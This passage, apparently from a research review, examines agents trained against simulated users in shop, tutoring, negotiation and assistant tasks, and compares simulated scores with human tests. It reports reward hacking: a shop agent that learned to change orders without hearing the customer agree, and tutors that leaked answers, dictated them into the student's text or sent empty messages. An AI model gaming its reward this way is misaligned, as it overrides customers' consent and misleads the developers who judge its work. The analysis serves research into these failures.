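Training did teach the agent to change orders without hearing the customer agree, which the score could not detect. In the shop tasks, the agent normally describes a change and waits for the customer's "yes". When the line dropped that "yes", the untrained model asked again 74 percent of the time and went ahead 18 percent of the time. After training with customers it could always hear, it went ahead 78 percent of the time. Presumably the simulated customers nearly always agreed, so waiting for an answer never raised the reward, which depends only on the final database. If a real customer's unheard reply were "no, wait", the agent could change the order anyway.

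A better way of assigning credit did help. Standard training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, as in the Rossi example. Bao and colleagues had the agent write a private note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and what its latest tool calls returned. Training then compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation. On the booking tasks with 40 percent lost, this raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success from 74.8 to 81.5 percent. An agent trained this way with fully audible customers still reached 80.8 percent on the bad line, so the choice of training method made a bigger difference than the choice of customer. One model, gpt-oss-120b, played the customer in both training and testing, so the comparison can't show whether the agent learned habits that work only on that model.

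A smaller experiment in the same study did change the model that played the customer. One agent trained with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b, and each was tested with both. Halfway through training, each agent outscored the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. By the end, the two were level with the larger customer, and the agent that had trained with it was 3 points ahead with the smaller one. Bao and colleagues trained each agent only once, and repeated tests varied by 3 to 10 points, so none of these gaps is reliable. Training also lasted only 40 steps, while exploitation in LOGIGEN took more than 600 to appear. The two setups differ too much to compare steps directly, but the smaller experiment may have stopped too early to find any exploitation.

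### Tutors paid for telling the answer

A tutoring agent can cheat more easily, because its simulated student is a language model that takes the test with the whole lesson still in its input. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor called TutorRL this way, rewarding it when the student solved the same problem again after the lesson.

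A tutor helping a student add up the prime factors of 85,085 can get a nearly maximal reward by writing that the answer is 53, because the student only has to copy it. If the tutor instead asks good questions and leaves the student to finish the sum, the student will sometimes get it wrong, and the reward will be lower. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for giving away the solution, with an adjustable weight λ. At λ = 0 the tutor gave away answers, or asked questions so small that they did the work for the student, such as "2+3=?", even when its prompt forbade this. Raising λ made the tutor give away fewer answers but also reduced the student's success. The penalty discourages the same behavior that the reward encourages, so the developer has to decide how many leaked answers and how much lost student success to accept.

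*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changes the test instead. Its training recipe, EDUARDO, tests the student model on a new problem with the same structure as the one taught, such as finding the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The student tries the new problem 16 times before the tutor teaches the original one, and 16 times after. For the second set of attempts, a program replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", so the student sees only its own messages. To raise the score, the tutor has to get the student to write down reasoning that the student can reuse.

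If p_pre and p_post are the shares of correct attempts before and after, the learning gain is

Δ = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre) when p_post is higher than p_pre, and

Δ = p_post − p_pre otherwise.

A student that goes from 3 to 9 correct attempts out of 16 has a gain of 6/13, or about 0.46. Dividing by the room for improvement makes progress on a hard problem count as much as progress on an easy one.

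The lesson must also pass two conditions, which another language model checks by majority vote over three readings. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not hand over the solution. Handing over includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything. The reward is

R = Δ × γ if the lesson passes both conditions and Δ is positive,

R = Δ if it passes both and Δ is zero or negative,

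R = −0.2 if it fails either.

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and penalizes long messages. A message of up to 150 tokens counts in full, and one of 300 tokens counts half. The tutor's private reasoning has a separate allowance.

Macina and colleagues tested whether a new problem and hidden messages are enough to stop a tutor from telling students the answer. They removed one element at a time from the training of a tutor with 4 billion parameters.

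| Training recipe | Simulated learning gain | Lessons that hand over the solution | Tutor's message rated above a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The simulated gain is nearly the same in every row, although the tutor without the two conditions gave away the solution twice as often as the full version. Hiding the tutor's words removes the reward for giving away the solution but adds no penalty, so training doesn't remove the habit. The 13 percent in the last row is unreliable because 27 percent of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away. Macina and colleagues ran each version only once, and an automatic scorer produced the ratings in the last column.

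The tutors also found ways around the hidden messages. Some told the student the answer and asked it to repeat it, which moved the answer into the student's own text. Others sent messages with no content and got credit for whatever the student gained by trying again. The rule about correct statements now also rejects lessons in which the tutor dictates what the student should write. The efficiency factor weights each message by its length, because otherwise a tutor could offset a long lecture with short filler. Each fix addresses a trick that someone noticed, and a longer training run may produce others.

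Simulated gain is therefore a poor way to rank tutors, even before any training. In this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro handed over the solution in 5 percent of lessons and produced a gain of 0.21. An untrained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters handed it over in 98 percent of lessons and produced a gain of 0.19. The difference in gain is well within the margin of error. TutorRL's gain was 0.13, against 0.14 for the model it started from, and it handed over the solution in 83 percent of lessons, against 93 percent. The handover rule here may be stricter than the one TutorRL trained with. Still, the test showed, without human students, that most of the improvement from that training did not carry over to a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

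EDUARDO's largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, learned some good habits that the reward did not explicitly target. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of its moves, and explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent. But it stopped assigning independent work altogether. Teachers gradually withdraw help so that students can solve later problems alone, and this training had no later problems because the test came right after a single lesson. Any outcome reward computed at the end of one conversation would also miss benefits that appear only in later problems. A developer could extend each episode to cover several problems, although each reward would then require several times as many conversations.

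Macina and colleagues also tested this tutor with a different simulated student, played by Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a different judge. The tutor's score for giving the right amount of support rose from 0.60 before training to 0.96. This is reasonable evidence that the tutor did not merely exploit the simulated student it was trained with. But the score measures teaching style, and the simulated student "learns" only in that its own earlier messages remain in its input. Only trials with real pupils can measure whether they remember the lesson.

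### Replacing the simulator

One remedy for agents exploiting an easy simulator is to train them with a better one. Wang, Yuan and colleagues compared two simulators by using each to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as the agent. In one task, the agent helped a user solve maths problems. In the other, it revised a document toward a target version that only the simulated user knew. The editing score, BLEU, measures how much the wording overlaps with the target.

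| Agent | Maths, correct answers | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Trained on fixed recordings | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Trained with a prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Trained with a fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training with the prompted simulator made the agent worse at editing than it was before training, by several times the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's tendency to accept bad edits and reveal the correct answer too early. The second tendency is the more likely cause because the reward compares the final document with the target. Praise for a bad edit doesn't raise the reward, but an agent that gets the simulator to reveal the target text can score well without learning to edit.

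Training with the fine-tuned simulator repaired the damage. It scored 34.6, against 33.8 for training on fixed recordings, but that difference is within the noise, as is its 2.2-point lead over the prompted simulator in maths. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned simulator as aligned with human behavior, but the conversations they trained it on came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The experiment is evidence that a less exploitable simulator is a better training partner, but it doesn't test whether making a simulator more human-like improves training.

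*MIMESIS*, from Meta, comes closer to that question because its simulator was trained on real conversations and on people's reports of why they wrote each message. It was also trained to show 13 awkward behaviors drawn from those reports, such as hiding a requirement, gradually shifting the goal and refusing to clarify. The researchers froze this simulator and trained one agent with it and another, in the same way, with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine user models not used in training.

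The agent that trained with the MIMESIS simulator scored higher with all nine. It averaged 29.54 against 26.10, and its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It led by 4.25 points even when the user was GPT-5.6, which is closely related to the model the other agent trained with. A further method raised the average to 31.09. The simulator writes a private thought before each message, and a coaching model turns that thought and the user's next message into a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the agent's reply that become more probable given the note. The finished agent works without the notes.

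This is the broadest test of the remedies across simulators. It makes it unlikely that the gains come from habits that work on only one simulator, but it doesn't rule out habits that work on all language models playing users. The nine results also aren't independent, since each user model tested the same trained agents.

*MIMESIS* offers some evidence that its simulator is about as hard to serve as real people. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 82.4 to 84.4 percent of τ-bench tasks when three leading commercial models played the customer, compared with 63.6 percent when people did. With simulators built for the purpose, including this one, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of the human rate. But 63.6 percent is also the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, some of the 20-point gap comes from the better agent,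 and a simulator that brings GPT-5.5 down to 63.6 percent may be harder to serve than people. Suh and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their trained assistants with people as well as with other simulators.

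## Human tests of negotiation agents trained in simulation

Some of the oldest direct evidence on whether gains from training in simulation carry over to people comes from negotiation, because the outcome is scored in points and researchers can pay strangers to bargain for them. Most of these tests use the Deal or No Deal game, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI lab introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017).

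### Books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and exchange messages about how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. At least one kind of item has value to both players, so they can't both score 10. When the conversation ends, each player separately enters the agreed split, and both get 0 if the entries conflict. After ten turns, a player may end the game without a deal, and both get 0.

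Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 of these negotiations between workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 80 percent ended in a deal. They then trained a small neural network to imitate the workers' messages and made a copy of it to serve as a negotiating partner. The original negotiated with the copy 4,086 times and learned from the points it won, by much the same reinforcement rule as in the Rossi example. They froze the copy, meaning it no longer learned, because when both networks learned, their messages drifted away from human language. Many later researchers used the same method.

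They also tried planning, a second method that needs no further training. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates, uses its own network to simulate the rest of the conversation five times from each, and sends the candidate that earns the most points on average.

Lewis and colleagues had four agents negotiate first with the imitation model and then with Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that the other player was human.

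| Agent | Points with simulated partner | Deals with simulated partner | Points with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points with the simulated partner and lowered it by 0.4 with people. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores is exactly zero. The table has no margins of error, so the 0.4-point loss could be chance, but there is no sign of the 1.7-point gain with people.

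Lewis and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their goal-driven agents beat imitation with people. That is true of the agent that used planning alone. The agents trained by reinforcement learning beat imitation only if failed negotiations are excluded, averaging 6.4 points without planning and 8.0 with it, against 6.2 for imitation. Excluding failures favors a stubborn agent, because the negotiations in which people refused its terms no longer count. The agent that combined both methods did outscore its human opponents, by 4.6 to 4.2, but partly by leaving both sides with nothing in 43 percent of games.

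The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. The imitation model eventually gave in, but people often preferred to score 0 points. The agents also often opened a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed their human partners. Low stakes may have made refusal easier. Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents a conversation, plus 5 cents for a maximal score, when they collected the original negotiations. If the test used similar terms, a worker who refused a deal lost a few cents at most.

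Some of the tactics worked on people. In one game the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person objected, it gave up four books that were worth nothing to it and kept the hats. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues had not programmed this bluff.

### Why the frozen partner accepts bad deals

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) traced the failure to the frozen partner. Because about 80 percent of the recorded negotiations end in a deal, a model that imitates them learns to agree whatever the terms. In one game from the paper, the single hat is worth 7 points to the partner. The trained agent says it will take the balls and the hat, and the partner replies "deal". The agent scores 8 and the partner scores 0, which the partner would also have got by walking away.

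The 80 percent figure can't be the whole explanation, since a perfect imitator would still refuse one time in five, and would refuse the worst offers most often. Lewis and colleagues also point out that there are only a few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a new one, so acceptance is often the single most probable reply. Their sampling method probably made acceptance even more likely, because it squares the model's probabilities before choosing. If the model gives "deal" a 30 percent chance and spreads the other 70 percent evenly over seven counter-offers, squaring and rescaling raises the chance of "deal" to 56 percent.

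With such a partner, a greedy demand almost never ends in 0 points, so the agent has no incentive to learn to concede. The agent in the invented example learned to demand 9 points for the same reason. Chawla and colleagues also had the trained agent negotiate with a copy of itself, and the two kept repeating what they wanted. A cross-simulator test like this would have exposed the problem before anyone paid a human participant.

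### A tougher partner

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. The first changes the reward, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe how people care about fairness:

U = x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y),

where x is the agent's points and y is the partner's. With a = b = 0 the agent cares only about its own points. With a = b = 0.75, the "fair" setting, the 8–0 deal above is worth 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2, while a 6–6 deal is worth 6.

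The second remedy is to train the agent with a partner that has already been through reinforcement learning, either a selfish one or a fair one, instead of with the imitation model. Any conversation that reaches 20 messages counts as a walkaway and scores 0. The selfish partner is the standard agent from the original recipe, and because it is stubborn, the new agent learns that refusals can lead to a score of 0. None of this requires new human data.

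Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three partners. They recruited participants on Prolific, allowed each person to take part only once, and collected about 100 conversations with each agent.

| Reward in training | Partner in training | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation model (standard recipe) | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
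| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

Among the agents that pursued only their own points, training with the selfish partner halved the walkaways and raised joint points from 10.28 to 12.09. The agent trained with the selfish partner earned 5.90 points for itself and the standard agent earned 5.58, which was not a significant difference. The standard error of the difference was about 0.48, so a real difference of less than a point would probably not have reached significance.

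The standard agent still scored higher when it closed a deal, with 6.96 points against 6.54, but it lost that advantage through its extra walkaways. The tougher training partner therefore mostly benefited the people, who earned 6.18 points instead of 4.70 and reported more satisfaction with the resulting agent than with the other two selfish ones. A developer who looked only at the agent's score would see little reason to change the training method.

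Chawla and colleagues credit this agent with finding creative deals. In their example, the person values only the book, and the agent gets the ball and two of the three hats, for 7 points against the person's 10. That is a good deal, but the agent left the person a hat that was worth 1 point to the agent and nothing to the person.

The remedy is a small version of domain randomisation. The natural next step would be to train one agent with many kinds of partner. Chawla and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable when the partner changed.

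Their results also show how much a score with people depends on the people tested. An agent trained with the standard recipe earned 5.58 points and reached a deal in 80 percent of its negotiations, compared with 4.3 points and 67 percent in the original study. Chawla and colleagues entered their participants in a lottery for a bonus that depended on performance and effort, which may have made them less willing to leave with nothing. They also trained their agent on about four times as many conversations, so the two agents weren't identical.

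### Coded offers and real money

In three other human tests, the agents exchange coded moves instead of sentences, which tests their strategy separately from their wording.

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, had agents negotiate which of six clauses to put in a contract. Each clause is worth a positive or negative number of points to each side, and each side can earn at most 12. An offer is a string of six zeros and ones, where 1 means the clause stays in. Two agents learned together from scratch, with no human data. Some agents received their own points as the reward. Others, called prosocial, received their points only if the deal was good for both sides and no alternative would have helped one side without hurting the other. A fifth agent learned to switch between the other four.

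The researchers then had 38 colleagues play three rounds against each of the five agents. The agents all averaged between 57 and 61 percent of the 12 points, whatever their training. The people's scores ranged from 39 to 62 percent, and the share of games that ended in a deal ranged from 72 to 93 percent. The two selfish agents closed the fewest deals.

Sunder and colleagues report that the two selfish agents beat people in 61 and 68 percent of games. Those figures must leave out failed negotiations, because one of the agents failed to reach a deal in 26 percent of games but is reported as tying in only 18 percent, and every failure is a tie at zero. Over all games, the two agents won about 45 and 50 percent. Participants earned a prize for outscoring the agent, so a deal that left them behind was worth no more to them than no deal, which may also have encouraged them to refuse.

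The study offers some support for training against a range of simulators. When playing people, each of the five agents scored between its worst and best results against the other agents. One selfish agent, for instance, scored 0.42 against another selfish agent, 0.73 against the prosocial agent it had trained with, and 0.61 against people. The range is wide, so it would be a poor predictor of an agent's score against people.

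In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues tried to correct the frozen partner during training. Whenever the learning agent made a move to which the partner assigned a low probability, an expert took over the partner's side and finished the negotiation, and the partner then trained on the result. This puts into practice the search for simulator errors that Dann and colleagues describe. The expert was a model trained on the full Deal or No Deal data, while the agents started from a deliberately poor subset. Kwon and colleagues estimate that people could do the expert's job in under a minute per negotiation.

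Kwon and colleagues had 101 Prolific participants each bargain with the new agent, the expert and three agents trained in the usual ways. The new agent did better relative to its opponents than an agent that mixed imitation with reinforcement learning, and its deals were more efficient than those of an agent trained by plain reinforcement learning. However, every agent, including the expert, scored fewer points on average than its human opponents. The researchers infer that people bargain harder than the recorded workers did. The expert may instead have accepted offers too readily, as the imitation models did in the earlier studies.

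An agent's "advantage" is its points minus its opponent's. A walkaway scores 0, the same as an even split, so an agent that usually gets fewer points than its opponent can raise its average by walking away. This may partly explain why plain reinforcement learning did well on advantage despite closing fewer deals.

Participants' opinions of the agents did not match the points the agents scored. Participants rated the new agent and the mixed agent as the most effective and most wanted these two to represent them, although the mixed agent had a smaller points advantage than the agent trained with plain reinforcement learning. Rewarding an agent for these opinions would therefore favour a different negotiator than rewarding it for points.

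In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers trained more than 100 agents on the negotiation game Deal or No Deal without any human data. Most trained against a growing population of earlier agents, and during play they search ahead through possible moves while guessing the opponent's private values. From these the researchers picked the two most competitive agents, the most cooperative one and the fairest one, and added an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning against itself. In 547 games, 129 people played against these five agents and were paid for every point, which gave them more at stake than participants in the other tests.

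| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against itself | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| Competitive, first | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive, second | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |
| Person playing a person | | | 6.93 |

The two competitive agents, which the researchers had chosen because they won the most points against other agents, won the fewest against people. The 95 percent margins on the agents' points are about 0.6 either way, so the order is uncertain, but there is no sign of their earlier lead.

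Joint outcomes transferred better to people. The researchers multiply the two sides' average points into a single score, which rewards deals that are good for both. The cooperative and fair agents scored highest both with other agents (44.5 and 42.6) and with people (41.4 and 44.2). The other three scored much higher with people than with agents. The agent trained against itself, for example, rose from 23.5 to 38.1. Simulation underestimated these three, probably because two stubborn agents block each other while a person makes some concessions. In the work of Lewis and colleagues, the simulated partner conceded too easily, so simulation overestimated how well agents would do with people.

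People made a deal in 96.2 percent of games with the agents and in 99.8 percent of 483 games with each other, compared with about 80 percent among the 2017 workers. Payment by the point and the coded offers probably both raised the deal rate. A simulator that copied the 2017 workers perfectly would therefore have refused far too many offers to represent these players accurately.

An agent's toughness mostly affected the other side's score. In the DeepMind test, the gap between best and worst was about 1.0 points for the agents and 2.3 for the people. The corresponding gaps were 0.8 and 1.6 for Chawla and colleagues' six agents, and 0.04 and 0.23 for the contract agents, where the maximum score is 1.

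### How language models bargain

The agents in these studies were small networks built for one game. General language models bargain differently, which matters because they now usually play the simulated counterpart.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and models play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has their own private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, both gain by trading it for a green one. Players take turns proposing trades, with three turns each. The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, who kept their gains, and then repeated the games with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and with a program written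 to maximise its expected profit.

In the version with three colours, people captured 59 percent of the possible gains, GPT-4o captured 62 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured less than either. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often turned these offers down. GPT-4o made cautious offers, sometimes giving up to five chips for one, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The copies then often missed better trades because they had already given away the chips they needed.

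People and models never played each other in this study, so the similar totals show only that people did about as well with people as models did with models. An agent trained against GPT-4o would adapt to generous offers and quick acceptance, but people would make one-for-one offers and often refuse. The two models date from 2024 and are now old, though developers trained later ones to be agreeable too.

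*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), reports the same weakness on the seller's side. They used a house sale in which the seller has a secret minimum of $225,000 and the buyer a secret maximum of $235,000. They compared recorded human negotiations with 100 negotiations by each of four small OpenAI models, with each model playing both sides. They fitted a curve to the sequence of offers to find each negotiator's anchor, the price around which its offers centre.

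People anchored near $230,000, the midpoint, and typically settled there. When the four models played the buyer, they all anchored at $225,000, and with two of them the typical deal closed at that price. That is the best price a buyer could get, so the failure is the seller's, although Shah and colleagues attribute it to the buyer misjudging what the house was worth. With three of the four models, the seller often revealed its minimum early, against its instructions.

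The models also responded poorly when Shah and colleagues changed the bargaining power by giving one side a better alternative or less time. When the prompt also described the house and similar sales nearby, GPT-4o mini's typical deal was $225,000 in all six situations, and GPT-4.1 nano's was between $233,800 and $235,000. Shah and colleagues had no human data for these situations, so it is unclear how much people's prices would have changed. Still, a simulated seller that settles at the same price whatever its alternatives would not teach a buyer when to press and when to yield.

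Researchers disagree on how much these differences matter. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, call the evidence mixed. They cite Qian and colleagues among the studies that suggest strong similarities between human and AI negotiations, although the people and AI agents in that study never negotiated with each other. As evidence of differences, they cite Kirshner and colleagues, whose language models bargained much like people but closed deals more often.

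Evidence from AI agents and from people may conflict on the effects of warmth. Vaccaro and Curhan describe a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warmer agents did better on every main measure. They also cite an experiment by Jeong and colleagues (2019), in which people who wrote warmly while haggling got worse prices. But other research on people found that showing positive emotion helps to close deals, so the human evidence is mixed.

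People also treat an opponent differently when they believe it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI. In their opening proposals, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI, and the gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. Lewis and colleagues told their participants that the agents were human, so their agents may have received better offers than an openly artificial negotiator would. Where companies must disclose that a negotiator is an AI, disclosure alone could create a gap between simulated and real scores, even before customers learn a particular agent's habits.

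### Training language models to bargain

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) comes closest to repeating the 2017 experiment with language models. Liao, Tomlin and Klein had models play Deal or No Deal against themselves and, over several rounds, trained them to imitate a filtered selection of their own games. They used a cooperative version of the game, in which the players share a goal, as well as competitive ones. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play, and with people the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the untrained ones.

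Training also improved the models' results with people, but by much less than in simulation. The untrained models must have scored close to zero for a 14-fold rise to be possible on such a short scale, presumably because they often failed to complete a valid deal. Learning to complete one would help with any partner. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether a model that can already play would become better with people after further training, or only more stubborn.

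Current work uses reinforcement learning on much larger models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a simulated seller, played by an untrained copy of the same model. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the final price, the reward for a deal is

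R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the buyer scores 0.75 for a price of $35, 0 for no deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget. A program intercepts any message in which the seller tries to sell below cost.

At first the buyer opened close to its full budget, but within about a dozen rounds of training it learned to open very low. Between rounds 12 and 20 the negotiations often ended in deadlock, and then the buyer learned to argue for its low offers and to concede when it had to. Training against a frozen partner in 2017 had not produced this behavior, which suggests that the simulated seller was firm enough to make greedy bargaining fail. The trained buyer won a larger share of the available gain than models more than ten times its size, and it kept its advantage against stronger sellers it had not faced in training and against hostile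 ones.

Those were cross-simulator tests, and every seller was a language model. The rule about cost stops the buyer from profiting when the seller breaks its own limit, but it doesn't require the seller to refuse a price of $31. A person might well refuse, as the workers in Lewis and colleagues' study refused deals that were better for them than no deal.

A search found no experiments in which people bargained with a language model trained by reinforcement learning on negotiation outcomes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes training on negotiations in which language models bargain with themselves, with rewards based on measures of how they bargained. A test with people would need to count walkaways and the points earned by both sides.

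## Human tests of assistants and game partners trained in simulation

Assistants that help with everyday requests have had the human test that language-model negotiators lack. Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant with different simulators but otherwise identically, then had people choose between some of the trained copies.

### One assistant and four simulators

The assistant was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. In each training conversation, the simulator pursued a goal drawn from WildChat, such as turning a web page into a PDF, over at most five messages. The assistant had to infer the goal from the messages. Two language models that were given the goal then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the average of their scores was the assistant's reward. Each training run used about 100,000 conversations.

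All four simulators were built on the same Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The basic one was prompted to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort. A second prompted version opened with a real WildChat user's first message and generated the rest. A third also drew a random persona for each conversation, such as an impatient user, a careless typist, or someone who asks side questions that no assistant could answer. The fine-tuned simulator also started with a real first message, but it had learned to write the later ones by training on the users' messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

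### What people chose

Suh and colleagues tested only three assistants with people: the untrained one, the one trained with the basic prompted simulator, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. They recruited 283 participants on Prolific. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement on a topic of their choice, while two of the assistants, unnamed, replied side by side. At every turn, the participant chose the better reply and explained the choice in at least 12 words. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, for at least five turns.

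| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic prompted simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people saw almost no difference between the trained and untrained assistants, though the interval leaves room for a small gain. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a real but modest improvement, as people still preferred the untrained assistant in about 42% of choices.

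The participants' explanations give some idea of what the assistants learned in training. Participants often liked the complete drafts and tidy structure of the assistant trained with the prompted simulator, but they also found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of what they had said earlier, though some found its responses too long or too literary.

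The test measures which reply people prefer at each turn, not the outcome of the conversation, and nobody rated the finished texts. Both assistants continue from the chosen reply, so if one asks a useful question and the participant answers it, the other can use the answer too. The design therefore probably undervalues an assistant that has learned to ask early and benefit later, which is the main thing that training on whole conversations is supposed to teach.

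### The same assistants with other simulators

Suh and colleagues also ran the most thorough cross-simulator test of this kind, pairing every assistant with every simulator. They added a second simulator that no assistant had trained with. It was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic prompted | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
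|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because any assistant scores higher with a more cooperative simulator. In the top row, where assistants were tested with the basic prompted simulator, the assistant trained with that simulator scores 88.5 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores 88.7. A developer who tested only with the prompted simulator would have had no reason to choose between them, although people preferred the second in 57 percent of choices. The second assistant scores almost ten points higher when tested with the two fine-tuned simulators, so testing across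 simulators identified the assistant that people preferred.

Testing with the fine-tuned simulators still gave results that were too generous. With both of them, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator beat the untrained one by 12 points, a gain that people did not see. The scores in the table come from the same kind of judging that served as the training reward, so some of the 12 points may reflect the judges' preference for long, tidy answers, which people only partly share. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real tasks held out from WildChat, three different judge models checked each reply against a list of requirements. The same assistant beat the untrained one in 55.4 percent of those comparisons, which is closer to the human result.

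Suh and colleagues also compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with real openings at different conversation lengths. When the partner was the prompted simulator with real openings, the gap between the assistants stayed about the same at every length. When it was the fine-tuned simulator, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations and the gap widened, as one would expect from the simulation lemma. But the averages at each length come from different conversations, and the longer ones may be harder. With people, the preferred assistant's lead also tended to grow over the turns, but each turn had only about 90 choices per pair, so the margin of error is around ten points.

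### A larger simulator

A weak model does not seem to explain the prompted simulator's failure. Suh and colleagues gave the persona version newer Qwen models, first with 14 billion parameters and then with 32 billion. The trained assistant met 57.7 percent of WildBench requirements with the original model, 57.5 percent with the 14-billion model and 59.2 percent with the 32-billion model, differences that chance could explain. The fine-tuned simulator did benefit from size. With 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it produced assistants that met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the requirements, though only the largest gave a clear improvement.

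Their explanation is that a better general model writes more fluent messages but not more humanlike ones. A larger fine-tuned model learns the human data more accurately. On conversations the models hadn't seen, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word piece, fell from 4.85 to 4.22 to 4.01 as model size increased. This fits the earlier finding that general ability and realism are only loosely related, but Suh and colleagues tested the effect of size only on WildBench, not with people.

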